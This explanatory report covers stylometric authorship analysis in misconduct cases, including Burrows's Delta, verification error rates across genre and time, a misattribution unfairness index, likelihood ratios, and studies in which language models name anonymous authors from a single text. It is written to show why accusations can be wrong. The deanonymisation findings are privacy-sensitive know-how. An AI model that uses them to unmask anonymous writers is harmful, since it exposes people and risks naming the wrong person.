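# Stylometric Authorship Evidence in Misconduct Investigations: False Allegations and How to Assess Reliability

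## What is stylometric evidence, and who uses it to accuse people?

Stylometry measures writing or coding habits to infer who wrote a text or program. Scholars first used it on old books of doubtful authorship. It now also serves as evidence against living people, for instance that a student did not write an essay or that a particular employee sent an anonymous letter.

Suppose someone sends the directors of a fifty-person company an unsigned two-page complaint about a manager. The company has years of email from all its staff, so a technician uses a program to compare the writing habits in those emails with the complaint and rank the fifty people by similarity. The manager now has a name at the top of a list, but the list does not show how many of the other forty-nine write in much the same way, or whether the author was on the staff at all. *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* (Wyss and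 Overdorf, 2025) describes a very similar situation, in which an organisation finds an anonymous Reddit comment about working conditions and could use stylometry to work out which employee posted it.

### Four different tasks

Ranking the office staff is an example of authorship attribution, which means choosing the most likely author from several candidates or ranking the candidates by likelihood. The program compares the questioned text, whose author is in dispute, with known writings, which are texts that each candidate certainly wrote.

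Authorship verification asks whether two texts, or a text and a set of known writings, share an author. A tutor who suspects that a student bought an essay has a verification problem, because there is only one candidate. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, note that any attribution problem can be broken down into verification problems, one for each candidate. Verification is harder to do well than attribution because, as Grant explains in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, the analysis yields a distance in style, and no principled threshold marks the point at which two texts are close enough to have the same author. One answer is the impostors method, which works like a police line-up. The program gathers texts by other people, the impostors, and repeatedly compares the questioned text with their writing and the candidate's, using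 a different random subset of the measurements each time. It accepts the candidate only if the candidate's writing is consistently closer to the questioned text than the impostors' writing is. The impostors represent the other people who might have written the text, known as the reference population, so the result depends on which impostors are chosen.

AI-text detection means judging whether a machine or a person wrote a text. The accusation that follows is a separate claim, that the person who signed the text did not write it. A detector usually has no known writings by the accused and relies on general patterns in human and machine prose. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a literature survey, separates this task from identifying which model produced a text and from cases where a person and a model wrote a text together. An essay that a student drafts and a chatbot reworks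 belongs in the last category, and neither "human" nor "machine" fits it.

Code attribution applies the same reasoning to software, since programmers have habits in how they name things, indent lines and divide a problem into parts. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, list its uses in software forensics, malware analysis and disputes over who owns code, along with a newer use by teachers who want to know whether a submission fits a student's earlier work. The evidence is fragile because formatting tools erase layout habits and beginners may not have a settled style. The method Yemets and Horváth tested did well on code from programming contests but no better than guessing on student coursework.

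### What the programs measure

Most methods count small features of a text, such as function words. These are words like "the", "of" and "but", which carry little meaning of their own but hold sentences together. They became known as evidence of authorship through work on the Federalist Papers, 85 newspaper essays published in 1787 and 1788 under the name Publius to argue for the new American constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve essays. According to Juola (2006), in *Authorship Attribution*, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace first looked for pairs of synonyms where the two men preferred different words. They found too few, so they compared how often each man used thirty function words. The rates pointed to Madison, as historians had already concluded by other means.

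How often someone uses "of" should depend more on the writer than on the topic, because every subject requires the word and few writers notice how often they use it. But the rate also depends on the kind of text. *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis* (Nini, 2023) reviews evidence that function words such as "of" vary more with genre than with author. This matters in an office investigation when the known writings are emails and the questioned text is a formal complaint. Researchers call such a difference between the compared texts a mismatch.

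Character n-grams are sequences of a fixed number of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. The phrase "of the" contains three four-character sequences: "of t", "f th" and " the". Counting them requires no knowledge of grammar, tolerates misspellings and works in any language, but the counts also reflect subject matter. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which appears in "if the" and "of the" but also in "grief therapy", so a program might link two texts because both discuss grief therapy.

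Punctuation is useful mainly when no editor has changed the text. To measure syntax, software labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on and then counts the patterns, so its labelling mistakes affect the result. Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues (2024) report in *Stylometry and forensic science* that researchers have proposed more than a thousand features and have not agreed on the best. Two competent analysts can therefore measure different things in the same letter.

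With learned embeddings, people do not choose which features to compare. Engineers train a neural network on many texts by known authors until it turns each text into a list of numbers, with texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors further apart. Such systems have won research competitions. As evidence, however, they are harder for an accused person to dispute than a count of commas, because it is hard to find out whether they respond to style, topic or something else. Grant makes a similar complaint about character sequences that have no linguistic meaning, arguing that an expert who cannot say what one author does that another does not is asking the court to trust a black box.

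### Individual style, and why it is not a fingerprint

Linguists call one person's own version of a language an idiolect. Coulthard (2004), in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, starts from the position that every native speaker has one, having built up a vocabulary over many years and come to prefer some words and combinations of words to others. Nini and colleagues propose that idiolects arise because people store the sequences they use often as ready-made units and produce them without thinking. Which sequences become units depends on what each person has heard, read and written. For example, one academic may habitually write "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that". On this theory, a person's grammar is a behavioural biometric, a trait of conduct that could identify them, as their way of walking might.

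Coulthard rejects the phrase "linguistic fingerprint" as misleading. Every fingerprint contains all the information needed to identify its owner, but even a very long writing sample shows only part of the writer's idiolect. Samples in real cases are short, and most suicide notes and threatening letters are well under 200 words. Grant cites an average of 248 words for the criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005, and research suggesting that standard methods perform poorly below 500. A person's style also varies, while their fingerprints do not. Nini reports that researchers have tested thousands of features without finding one that stays constant for each author across time and genre.

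The theory can be useful even if it is only partly true. Grant separates the claim that everybody's style is unique from the much weaker claim that two particular people write differently. An analyst choosing between Hamilton and Madison needs only the weaker claim, but the answer then holds only for a choice between those two.

### A worked example: Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, is a measure of the distance in style between two texts. Nini counts it among the greatest achievements of the field, and it is simple enough to do on paper. The analyst takes the commonest words in a collection of texts and works out how often each occurs in the questioned text and in each candidate's writing, as a percentage of all words. The next step turns each percentage into a z-score: subtract the collection's average for that word, then divide by the standard deviation,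 which measures how much the rate usually varies from text to text. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Δ(Q, A) = (1/N) × Σ |z(Q) − z(A)|

Q is the questioned text, A is the candidate's writing and N is the number of words counted. Real analyses use hundreds or thousands of words, but the invented example below uses three, with z-scores in brackets.

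| | "the" | "of" | "but" | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the collection, % | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Questioned text, % | 7.0 (+1) | 3.5 (+1) | 0.4 (−1) | |
| Candidate A, % | 6.5 (+0.5) | 3.25 (+0.5) | 0.45 (−0.5) | 0.5 |
| Candidate B, % | 5.0 (−1) | 3.0 (0) | 0.6 (+1) | 1.67 |

The z-scores keep common words from outweighing rarer ones, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in "but" counts as much as a difference of one point in "the". Candidate A differs from the questioned text by 0.5 on every word, so A's distance is 0.5. Candidate B differs by 2, 1 and 2, so B's distance is the average, 1.67. The method therefore selects A as the closer match.

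Suppose that neither A nor B wrote the complaint. The author was Carla, who left the company in the spring and whose rates are 6.9, 3.45 and 0.42. Her z-scores would be +0.9, +0.9 and −0.8, and her distance from the questioned text would be about 0.13, far smaller than A's. But nobody loaded Carla's emails into the program, so the figures for A and B don't change, and A still ranks first because the formula cannot return "none of these".

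A better formula would not help. Nini reports that a variant called Cosine Delta identifies authors more reliably, because it compares the pattern of a writer's departures from the average and ignores their size. But A overuses "the" and "of" and underuses "but" in the same proportions as the questioned text, so A's distance is zero, a perfect match, and A would rank ahead of Carla even if she were on the list. Such a coincidence is much less likely when the comparison uses hundreds of words instead of three. Even then, the manager cannot tell from a small distance how many other people would score equally well. A likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under rival explanations, is meant to fill that gap.

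### Who is on the list

A comparison is closed-set if it assumes that the true author is among the candidates, and open-set if it allows that the author may not be. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) defines the open-set task to include detecting that the author is missing, which Delta failed to do for Carla. Juola calls the open-set version much harder.

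The Federalist Papers made a fair closed set, since Hamilton and Madison both claimed the essays and historians were not considering a third author. Few accusations start with such a reliable list of candidates. Coulthard observes that a forensic linguist normally chooses among fewer than a dozen people, and often between two, because other clues have already narrowed the field. If those clues are wrong, the real author may not be on the list, but the linguistic comparison will still pick someone. Wyss and Overdorf tested this situation by training a program on the comments of a group of Reddit users, then giving it comments by someone outside the group. Every answer was therefore a false positive, a result that says a person wrote a text when they did not. These errors were not random, and tended to fall on people who shared the real author's native language, gender or generation.

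Grant holds that the police or other investigators are responsible for the list, because they have the evidence that the author must be one of the people named. The linguist can then give a conditional opinion that, among these candidates, the evidence is stronger for A than for the others. In the office example, that opinion would be worth little until someone had ruled out former staff, contractors and the manager's acquaintances. Someone would also have to ask whether one person wrote the complaint, since three colleagues might well have drafted it together. Grant argues that attribution makes sense only where there is reason to believe that a single person wrote the text, or a specified part of it.

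### Leads and proof

Several kinds of organisation act on these results. University panels hear cases in which a style comparison or a detector suggests that a student bought an essay or generated it with a machine. Employers try to find out who wrote anonymous messages, and did so before the software existed. Grant mentions the German linguist Hannes Kniffka, who worked in the 1970s on a dispute over who had written an edition of a company newsletter. Criminal investigators seek analysis of ransom notes, threats and contested confessions. Newsrooms check whether the person named on an article wrote it, and sometimes try to identify an anonymous author. A publisher may want to know whether a ghostwriter or a chatbot wrote a manuscript, and a security firm whether two pieces of malware have the same author. The same program can expose a blackmailer or a whistle-blower, and Grant regards nearly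 every authorship analysis as an intrusion into somebody's privacy that needs a justification.

A stylometric result can be used as an investigative lead, which tells people where to look next, or as proof, on which they impose a penalty. Courts and disciplinary panels differ in how much proof they require. A lead can be wrong quite often and still be useful if somebody checks it. Grant describes a search among 114,000 authors on message boards in which, in nearly half the trials, a single post was enough to bring up the same writer's other posts among the first thirty results. A detective with phone records or payment data could narrow down those thirty results, most of which would point to people other than the writer.

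In the Unabomber case, a comparison of writing style served as a lead. The Unabomber posted bombs to people in the United States from 1978 to 1995. After newspapers published his long manifesto, relatives of Theodore Kaczynski recognised the ideas and style and gave the FBI his letters. Agents listed more than six hundred points of comparison and used them to obtain a warrant to search his cabin, where they found bomb-making materials and more writing. Faced with that evidence, he pleaded guilty. In London in August 2004, police needed proof of authorship rather than a lead. They had arrested a terrorism suspect, Dhiren Barot, and could hold him for only forty more hours without proof that he had written a document of about thirty pages, so they asked Grant to supply it.

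Cammarota and colleagues found that the use of stylometry in legal cases was still very limited, while Grant describes a marked growth in authorship work since 2000, much of it in criminal cases that never reached court. If a case stays out of court, an opposing expert may never challenge the analysis. The office complaint would probably stay out of court too, unless someone lost a job over it. Before treating the ranking as more than a lead, the company would need a different kind of evidence against A, such as a draft on A's computer or a detail in the complaint that only A could have known.

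## How often do the methods name the wrong person, and whom?

Published error rates for stylometry range from almost zero to well over half. Much of the variation depends on how many words the program analyzes, whether the texts share a genre and period, and whether the true author is among the candidates. Real accusations tend to involve poor conditions, such as a short letter and known writings of a different kind from years earlier, so tests that reproduce those conditions are the most informative.

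### Different genres and different years

*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these conditions reduce accuracy. The researchers built AVShift, a collection of more than 150,000 pairs of German texts posted between 2004 and 2025. The texts come from a fan-fiction website where the same people publish stories, review one another's stories and chat in a forum. For each pair, a program had to decide whether one person wrote both texts, a task called authorship verification. Half the pairs shared an author. To stop programs from succeeding on subject matter alone, the researchers drew same-author pairs from different stories, reviews of different works and different forum threads.

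The researchers compared programs that count features (one used more than 4,000), programs that use learned embeddings, and large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The best was Google's Gemma, a language model they trained further on this task. It scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews, 0.80 on pairs of stories and 0.78 on pairs of forum posts. When the two texts came from different genres, the highest score was 0.77, for a review paired with a forum post, and pairs that included a story scored lower.

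These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's "same author" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the real same-author pairs that the program finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 is perfect, but 0.77 is harder to interpret. Each of the invented programs below judges 100 pairs of texts by the same author and 100 pairs by different authors.

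| Program | Same-author pairs found | Different-author pairs wrongly linked | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 77 | 23 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Cautious | 65 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Eager | 90 | 44 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Answers "same author" every time | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

False positives, the wrongly linked pairs, matter most to someone facing an accusation. Their number can vary widely between programs with the same F1 score. Three programs that score 0.77 wrongly link 4, 23 and 44 of every hundred pairs of texts by different people. If the balanced program compared the anonymous office complaint with the emails of forty-nine innocent employees, it would wrongly link about eleven of them to the complaint. Scores near 0.7 call for caution because, as the last row shows, a program that links every pair gets 0.67 on a test like this one.

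Genre does so much damage because people change their habits along with the kind of text. When Kiefer and colleagues mapped each author's feature counts in each genre, the points clustered by genre and not by author. They then gave every feature a stability score:

stability = 1 − (variation within one author across genres) / (variation between authors)

A feature with a positive score differs more between people than within one person's writing. Across all three genres, 80% of the features had positive scores, but only 48% did when reviews were compared with stories. The most stable features also changed from one pair of genres to another, so an analyst who finds that semicolons distinguish staff well in emails cannot assume the same for a formal complaint. Training on a mixture of genres helps to some extent. Gemma lost about 0.2 on reviews when trained only on stories or forum posts, but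 much less when trained on a mixture.

Accuracy also falls as the time between two texts grows. Kiefer and colleagues sorted the pairs in each genre by the gap between the texts, in one-year steps up to ten years. On reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 for texts less than a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. On stories and forum posts, it started lower and fell by about 0.08. Much of the decline came early, after the first year. The researchers conclude that in high-stakes uses, verification is reliable only for documents written fairly close together in time, unless someone adapts the program. An employer comparing a suspect's eight-year-old emails with a new anonymous letter is well outside that range.

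AVShift also covers the arrival of chatbots. It divides the texts into four periods, the last from 2023 to 2025, and tests a program on each period after training it on the other three. Scores varied but followed no trend, and the program's score on forum posts was highest in the last period, at 0.74. Earlier work by Richburg and colleagues (2024), which Kiefer and colleagues cite, suggests that AI assistance can make different people's writing more alike and so raise false positives in particular. The AVShift results don't fit easily with this.

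The two findings may be compatible. The AVShift texts aren't labelled for AI assistance, and fan-fiction writers have reservations about AI, so the last period may contain little AI-assisted prose. F1 is also a poor measure of false positives. If chatbots push everybody's prose towards one style, a program will correctly link more texts by the same author, but it will also wrongly link more texts by different authors. In the table above, moving from the balanced program to the eager one nearly doubles the wrong links and leaves F1 at 0.77. The AVShift results are therefore no reason to dismiss the concern about false positives.

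AI assistance can also remove evidence of authorship. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) reports that AI rewriting substantially weakened the signs of authorship in personal messages, but had much less effect on writing whose topic identifies the author. If a chatbot has polished an anonymous complaint, the remaining clues may mostly concern what the writer knows, much of which colleagues also know.

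### Short texts and shared topics

Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *GerAV*, ran a larger test of German verification, with over 400,000 pairs of posts from Twitter and Reddit. Among the existing methods they tried, F1 rose sharply with text length, from about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1.0 at 900 words. Few anonymous letters are that long. Tweets in the collection averaged 34 words and single Reddit posts just under 70. The researchers recommend setting a minimum length before using such a program in practice.

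Some programs benefit more from longer texts than others. A version of Gemma trained on a mixture of short and long texts improved up to around 500 words and then got worse, while one trained on people's combined posts did better on long texts. A vendor's accuracy figure for one kind of text, such as essays, may therefore not apply to another, such as chat messages.

To measure the effect of topic, *GerAV* grouped Reddit's forums into 14 subject areas and compared pairs of texts from the same area with pairs from different areas. F1 was 0.06 lower on average when the subject changed. The paper interprets this modest loss as a sign that the programs rely partly on content but still detect style. Shared content can lead a program to attribute two people's texts to one author, as with the texts about grief therapy, and a change of subject can lead it to attribute one person's texts to two. The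 first error is a particular risk in office cases, because colleagues write about the same products, meetings and manager.

Performance also depends on the language of the training text. A version of Gemma trained on German tweets scored 0.82 on other German tweets, while one trained on English tweets scored 0.70 on them. Testing a program on English prose therefore doesn't show that it works on other languages or kinds of writing.

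### Naming an author without a list

In both German tests, the program compared two texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026). The models had no writing samples from known authors, no list of candidates and no internet access, so they could use only what they had learned in training.

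The main test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or disclosed who wrote which, so no model could have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped to run the conference, did all the tests on these reviews himself so that his colleagues never saw them. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, or 50% if small differences such as an abbreviated first name count as errors. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

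The researchers also collected 1,258 recent Reddit comments of at least 200 words and asked for each writer's username. Fable 5.2 was right for 31% of the comments, but its accuracy depended heavily on how much the person had posted in the same forum over a year. It was 69% for users with more than 500 posts and comments, 13% for users with one to 50, and 2% for users with none.

The most likely explanation is exposure, meaning how much of a person's writing, or writing about them, was in the model's training data. Companies do not disclose that data, so Desai and colleagues measured exposure indirectly by giving the model only a name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings predicted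 its success better than posting activity did. Short stories showed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 identified every author with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, but named the right author for only 4% of the stories by people without a profile there.

Longer reasoning widens the range of accounts the model can identify a little. For Reddit accounts slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. For unfamiliar accounts, it stayed at zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%.

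The 55% figure therefore applies to people with a public record in one research field, which most of the fifty people in the office lack. If the manager pastes the complaint into a chatbot and asks who wrote it, the chatbot has almost no basis for an answer, and any name it gives is likely to be wrong.

### What the wrong answers looked like

How readily a model names an author depends on the prompt. In most of the tests, Desai and colleagues used a long prompt that asked for a list of observations and told the model to give its "best answer even when you are unsure". They also tried a short prompt that only asked who wrote the text. The table shows Fable 5.2's results on 500 Reddit comments and 500 published, signed peer reviews. Both samples had more than the usual share of familiar writers.

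| Texts | Prompt | Gave a name | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Reddit comments | Short | 296 | 157 | 139 |
| 500 Reddit comments | Long | 480 | 181 | 299 |
| 500 peer reviews | Short | 294 | 128 | 166 |
| 500 peer reviews | Long | 442 | 134 | 308 |

On the peer reviews, the long prompt, which pressed the model for an answer, produced 148 more names but only six more correct ones. Most of the added names were of people who had nothing to do with the text. Investigators under pressure to find a culprit are likely to prompt the model the same way.

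A second check is to repeat the question, which filters out many unstable guesses but not consistent mistakes. The researchers gave Fable 5.2 each of 1,240 Reddit comments five times. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in each run, but individual answers changed, mostly from one wrong answer to another. The model gave the same answer all five times for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers were right. An investigator who treated five matching answers as confirmation would still have been wrong about the other 94, nearly one in four.

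The models' explanations are no more reliable as a guide to whether the name is right. After right answers, the models tended to discuss technical reasoning or earlier research that the reviewer had mentioned. After wrong ones, they tended to describe the general layout of a review or remark that its author was anonymous. But the outside facts in the explanations were nearly always true. Desai and colleagues used a model with web search to check more than 5,000 such claims about the ICML reviews, and the search supported about 96% of them. The claims came from four models that each named the wrong reviewer, or none, more than half the time. A manager who confirms the facts in a chatbot's explanation has therefore learned little about whether it named the right person.

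Fable 5.2 correctly identified the author of a signed review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, mainly from three clues. The reviewer described themselves as a wellbeing researcher, took a specialist view of whether economic growth makes people happier, and used British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. These clues narrow the field to a few specialists, but they would fit a close colleague almost as well, so a similar attribution could name that colleague instead.

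In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. Much of the identifying information was in the subject matter, so the most plausible wrong answers are probably other people who work on the same subject. Well-known people may also be at greater risk, since a model without a list of candidates can only suggest names it has learned, though the tests above do not measure that.

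Fable 5.2's stated confidence gave some indication of which answers were wrong. On the recent public texts, 87% of its answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more were right, and only 0.3% of all its answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of at least 80%. Such confident errors made up 3.3% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers and 5.1% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's average stated confidence was 43%, although only about 5% of its answers were right.

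Models seldom declined to answer. Fable 5.2 gave no name for 6.9% of the documents, counting blocked requests, refusals and replies that the author was anonymous. Only 50 of its 162 refusals and "anonymous" replies mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. Of the 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer for 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the interface for software developers. A refusal in one product therefore offers little protection if the accuser can use another.

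A list of candidates raises accuracy but doesn't remove the errors. For 2,000 ICML reviews, the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it that the author was on the list. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. However, some reviewers had kept their names off the list, and about 16% of these reviews came from people who weren't on it. For those reviews, the model had been told something false, and any name it picked from the list was bound to be wrong. The manager who leaves Carla out of the office comparison makes the same mistake.

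The models identified authors less often when AI had helped write the text. Fable 5.2 named the author of 45% of the published peer reviews that Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classified as human-written, 24% of those it classified as mixed, and under 4% of those it classified as machine-written. Fable 5.2 also did better on longer texts, naming the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000.

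### The Misattribution Unfairness Index

An overall error rate does not show who is wrongly named. Two programs might each be wrong a third of the time, but one's mistakes might be spread thinly over thousands of people while the other's fall repeatedly on the same few. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) introduces a measure of this difference, the Misattribution Unfairness Index (MAUI).

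The index applies to programs that rank a large pool of candidates by similarity to a questioned text. An investigator would normally look at the top of the ranking, perhaps the first ten names, so appearing there can bring unwelcome attention. The index uses four steps to measure how unevenly a program distributes those places.

1. Choose a cut-off, k. With k = 10, the index looks at the ten highest-ranked people for each text.
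2. Work out how often each person would appear there by chance. If N_h people are in the pool and the program ranks them for N_q questioned texts, the expected count is E_k = (k / N_h) × N_q, rounded up.
3. For each person j, count the actual appearances, c_j, and note the excess over E_k. Anyone at or below the expected count contributes zero.
4. Add up the excesses and divide by the largest total possible, which occurs when the same k people fill the top k places for every text.

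In one line:

MAUI_k = Σ max(0, c_j − E_k) / (k × (N_q − E_k))

The result runs from 0, where nobody appears more often than chance predicts, to 1, where the same people appear every time. Suppose an office of 50 people receives 20 anonymous notes and the manager looks at the top five names for each. By chance, each person should appear 5/50 × 20 = 2 times. If one employee appears 11 times, three appear 4 times each and nobody else appears more than twice, those four exceed the expected count by 9, 2, 2 and 2, a total of 15. The largest possible total is 5 × (20 − 2) = 90, so the index is 15/90, or about 0.17. The index is low even though one employee was in the top five for more than half the notes.

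Alipoormolabashi and colleagues tested five embedding programs on blogs, fan fiction and Reddit. The Reddit pool held 111,396 candidates, with questioned texts from 25,000 of them. On Reddit, LUAR, a program built for authorship work, was the most accurate by a wide margin, placing the true author in the top eight 82% of the time. Its unfairness index for the top ten was 0.12, compared with 0.31 for SBERT, a general-purpose program for comparing the meaning of sentences. The fairest program scored 0.09 but placed the true author in the top eight only 8% of the time. More accurate programs were not consistently fairer or less fair. On blogs, LUAR was again the most accurate but was the second most unfair.

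The figures for some individuals are much higher than the averages. On Reddit, LUAR put one person in the top ten 9.75 times as often as expected, and SBERT put one person there 39 times as often. Under LUAR, 4,290 people appeared more than twice as often as expected, and 54 appeared more than five times as often. These multiples may be too low, because the formula gives an expected count of 3 for this test (2.24 before rounding), but the published ratios fit a divisor of 4. Dividing by 3 would raise the two extreme cases to 13 and 52.

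### Why average writers carry more risk

The people who appeared too often mostly had unremarkable styles. The researchers averaged the embeddings of everyone in the pool to find its centre, then measured each person's distance from it. People closer to the centre ranked higher on average for texts chosen at random.

Burrows's Delta illustrates the reason. Suppose writers' z-scores follow a bell curve, independently for each word. A person whose rates are all exactly average has a z-score of 0 on every word and a typical Delta of about 0.80 from a random text. For a typical person, Delta is about 1.13, because their own departures from the average add to those of the text. The average writer is therefore closer than most people to nearly any text. The true author should usually be closer still, but if that author is not on the list, as Carla was not, the average writer has a good chance of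 ranking first.

In the Reddit and blog tests, the people whom programs found most easily from their own texts lay farther from the centre than people chosen at random. So a guilty person with an unusual style is easier to catch than one with an ordinary style, and an innocent person with an unusual style is less likely to be wrongly named.

Alipoormolabashi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with chance has limits. A useful program ranks people by resemblance, which a random order ignores. If a threat is written in a regional dialect, other people who use that dialect will rank above the rest of the pool, and some of this "unfairness" comes from real evidence. The researchers still chose the random order, arguing that a suspect's membership of a group should not bring scrutiny on everyone in it. They also picked the questioned texts at random, whereas the texts in real cases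 come from particular people in particular places, so a person's actual risk could be higher or lower. The index counts only people who appear too often, so it does not measure the harm of overlooking a real author.

### Demographic differences

Wyss and Overdorf tested whether similarities in writing within a group lead to false accusations. They collected Reddit comments from people who displayed their native language, gender or year of birth beside their username. They trained a program on about 5,000 words by each person, then used it to attribute new comments to one of 4, 8 or 16 candidates. When the true author was among the candidates, they found no bias. Accuracy did not depend on the mix of native and non-native speakers, genders or generations, and the program made mistakes on each group's texts at about the same rate.

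The tendency to pick someone from the real author's own group appeared only when that author was off the list. Among non-native speakers of English, it was stronger when they all shared a first language than when they had different ones. Some of the differences disappeared with only four candidates. The people in the study were long-term Reddit users who mostly wrote English well, so the size of the effect among weaker writers is unknown. Still, the result undermines the common reassurance that a program treats all groups alike in a closed set, where the real author is on the list. That could be true of a program whose errors concentrate on one group when the real author is missing.

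Language models show demographic differences of another kind. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Berman and colleagues asked eleven models who had said various quotations, with speakers balanced for fame and demographic group. Accuracy differed widely by the speaker's race and gender. The gap appeared mainly when the models had to infer the speaker from indirect evidence, as they would with a new anonymous text, and was much smaller when they could recall the quotation.

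A shared background can also look like independent support for an accusation. Suppose the office complaint came from a former contractor whose first language is Polish, and the program ranks a Polish employee first. The manager rereads the complaint, notices some phrasing that sounds Polish, and feels more certain. But that phrasing may be why the program ranked the employee first, in which case the manager has counted the same clue twice. Evidence against this employee in particular would have to distinguish them from other Polish speakers who could have written the complaint, including the contractor.

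## What does a confidence score say about a suspect?

Suppose the program that ranked the Polish employee first also prints "95% match" beside the name. The manager will probably read this as a 95% chance that the employee wrote the complaint. No program can calculate that chance from the texts alone, because it also depends on how many other people could have written the complaint and on the rest of the evidence. The manager wants the fourth quantity below, but the printed figure could be any of the first three.

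| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Similarity score | How close two texts are on the program's own scale |
| Classifier probability | How the program divides 100% among the candidates on its list |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable the evidence is if the candidate wrote the text than if someone else did |
| Probability of authorship | How likely it is that the candidate wrote the text, given all the evidence |

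### Scores and percentages

A similarity score has meaning only on the scale of the program that produced it. The impostors method gives a number between 0 and 1, and embedding programs such as LUAR give a measure of closeness that cannot exceed 1. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) warn in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that such numbers are useful for comparing one result with another but cannot be read as probabilities. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to authorship, such as text length. The method in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* tends to give shorter texts higher raw scores, so a two-line note could score higher than a two-page letter even if the evidence of authorship is no stronger.

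A classifier's percentage looks more like a probability because the percentages for all the candidates add up to 100. But the program gets them by dividing 100% among the people on its list. In the worked example of Burrows's Delta, candidate A was 0.5 from the questioned text and candidate B was 1.67 away. Softmax, a common formula for turning distances into percentages, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of minus each distance and divides each result by the total, which gives A 76% and B 24%. A's percentage can change even though A's writing stays the same. It rises to 97% if the designer first multiplies the distances by three to sharpen the contrast. If someone adds Carla, the real author, to the original calculation, A drops to 36% and Carla gets 52%.

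Yemets and Horváth examined whether confidence scores could separate a code-attribution program's reliable answers from its unreliable ones, so that the program could withhold answers when confidence was low. The scores could not separate them on the most realistic student coursework.

### Similarity and typicality

The likelihood ratio compares two probabilities:

LR = P(evidence | the candidate wrote the text) / P(evidence | someone else wrote it)

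The vertical bar means "given that". In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) describe the top line as similarity and the bottom line as typicality, or how common the shared features are in the reference population. A ratio of 1 favours neither side, and a ratio below 1 favours an author other than the candidate.

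Suppose the complaint has two spaces after every full stop, as A's emails always do. If one in fifty of the other possible authors has the same habit, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.02, or 50. But if the complaint quotes figures that only the accounts department had, the relevant comparison is with that department. If 40% of its staff also use two spaces, the ratio falls to 2.5, even though A's emails are just as similar to the complaint as before.

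Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, tested what happens when a method ignores typicality. He simulated a population of 1,000 sources, which could be speakers or panes of glass, each with a value on one invented measurement. The population mean was 0, with a standard deviation of 2 between sources and 1 between repeated measurements of the same source. Because he set these figures himself, he could calculate the true likelihood ratio, which is impossible in a real case. The ratios below follow from his figures. He used suspects with averages of 0 and 2, and the last row applies the same formula to a more unusual suspect.

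| Suspect's average | Questioned item | Difference | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 82 |

The top and bottom rows are both perfect matches, but one is nearly worthless as evidence and the other is fairly strong. The questioned items in the middle rows are equally far from the suspect's average, but the one farther from the population's average is worth twice as much as evidence. Morrison's methods based on similarity alone gave poor estimates of the true ratios, while the better of the methods that counted both similarity and typicality came reasonably close.

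Many programs still ignore typicality, which is riskiest for people with average styles, who turn up too often near the top of rankings. Ghatpande and colleagues, for example, used a similarity-only score for their embedding systems because the better alternative needs several texts by each author, and they had only two per author.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how a likelihood ratio should change an existing belief. The rule is simplest when written in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1.

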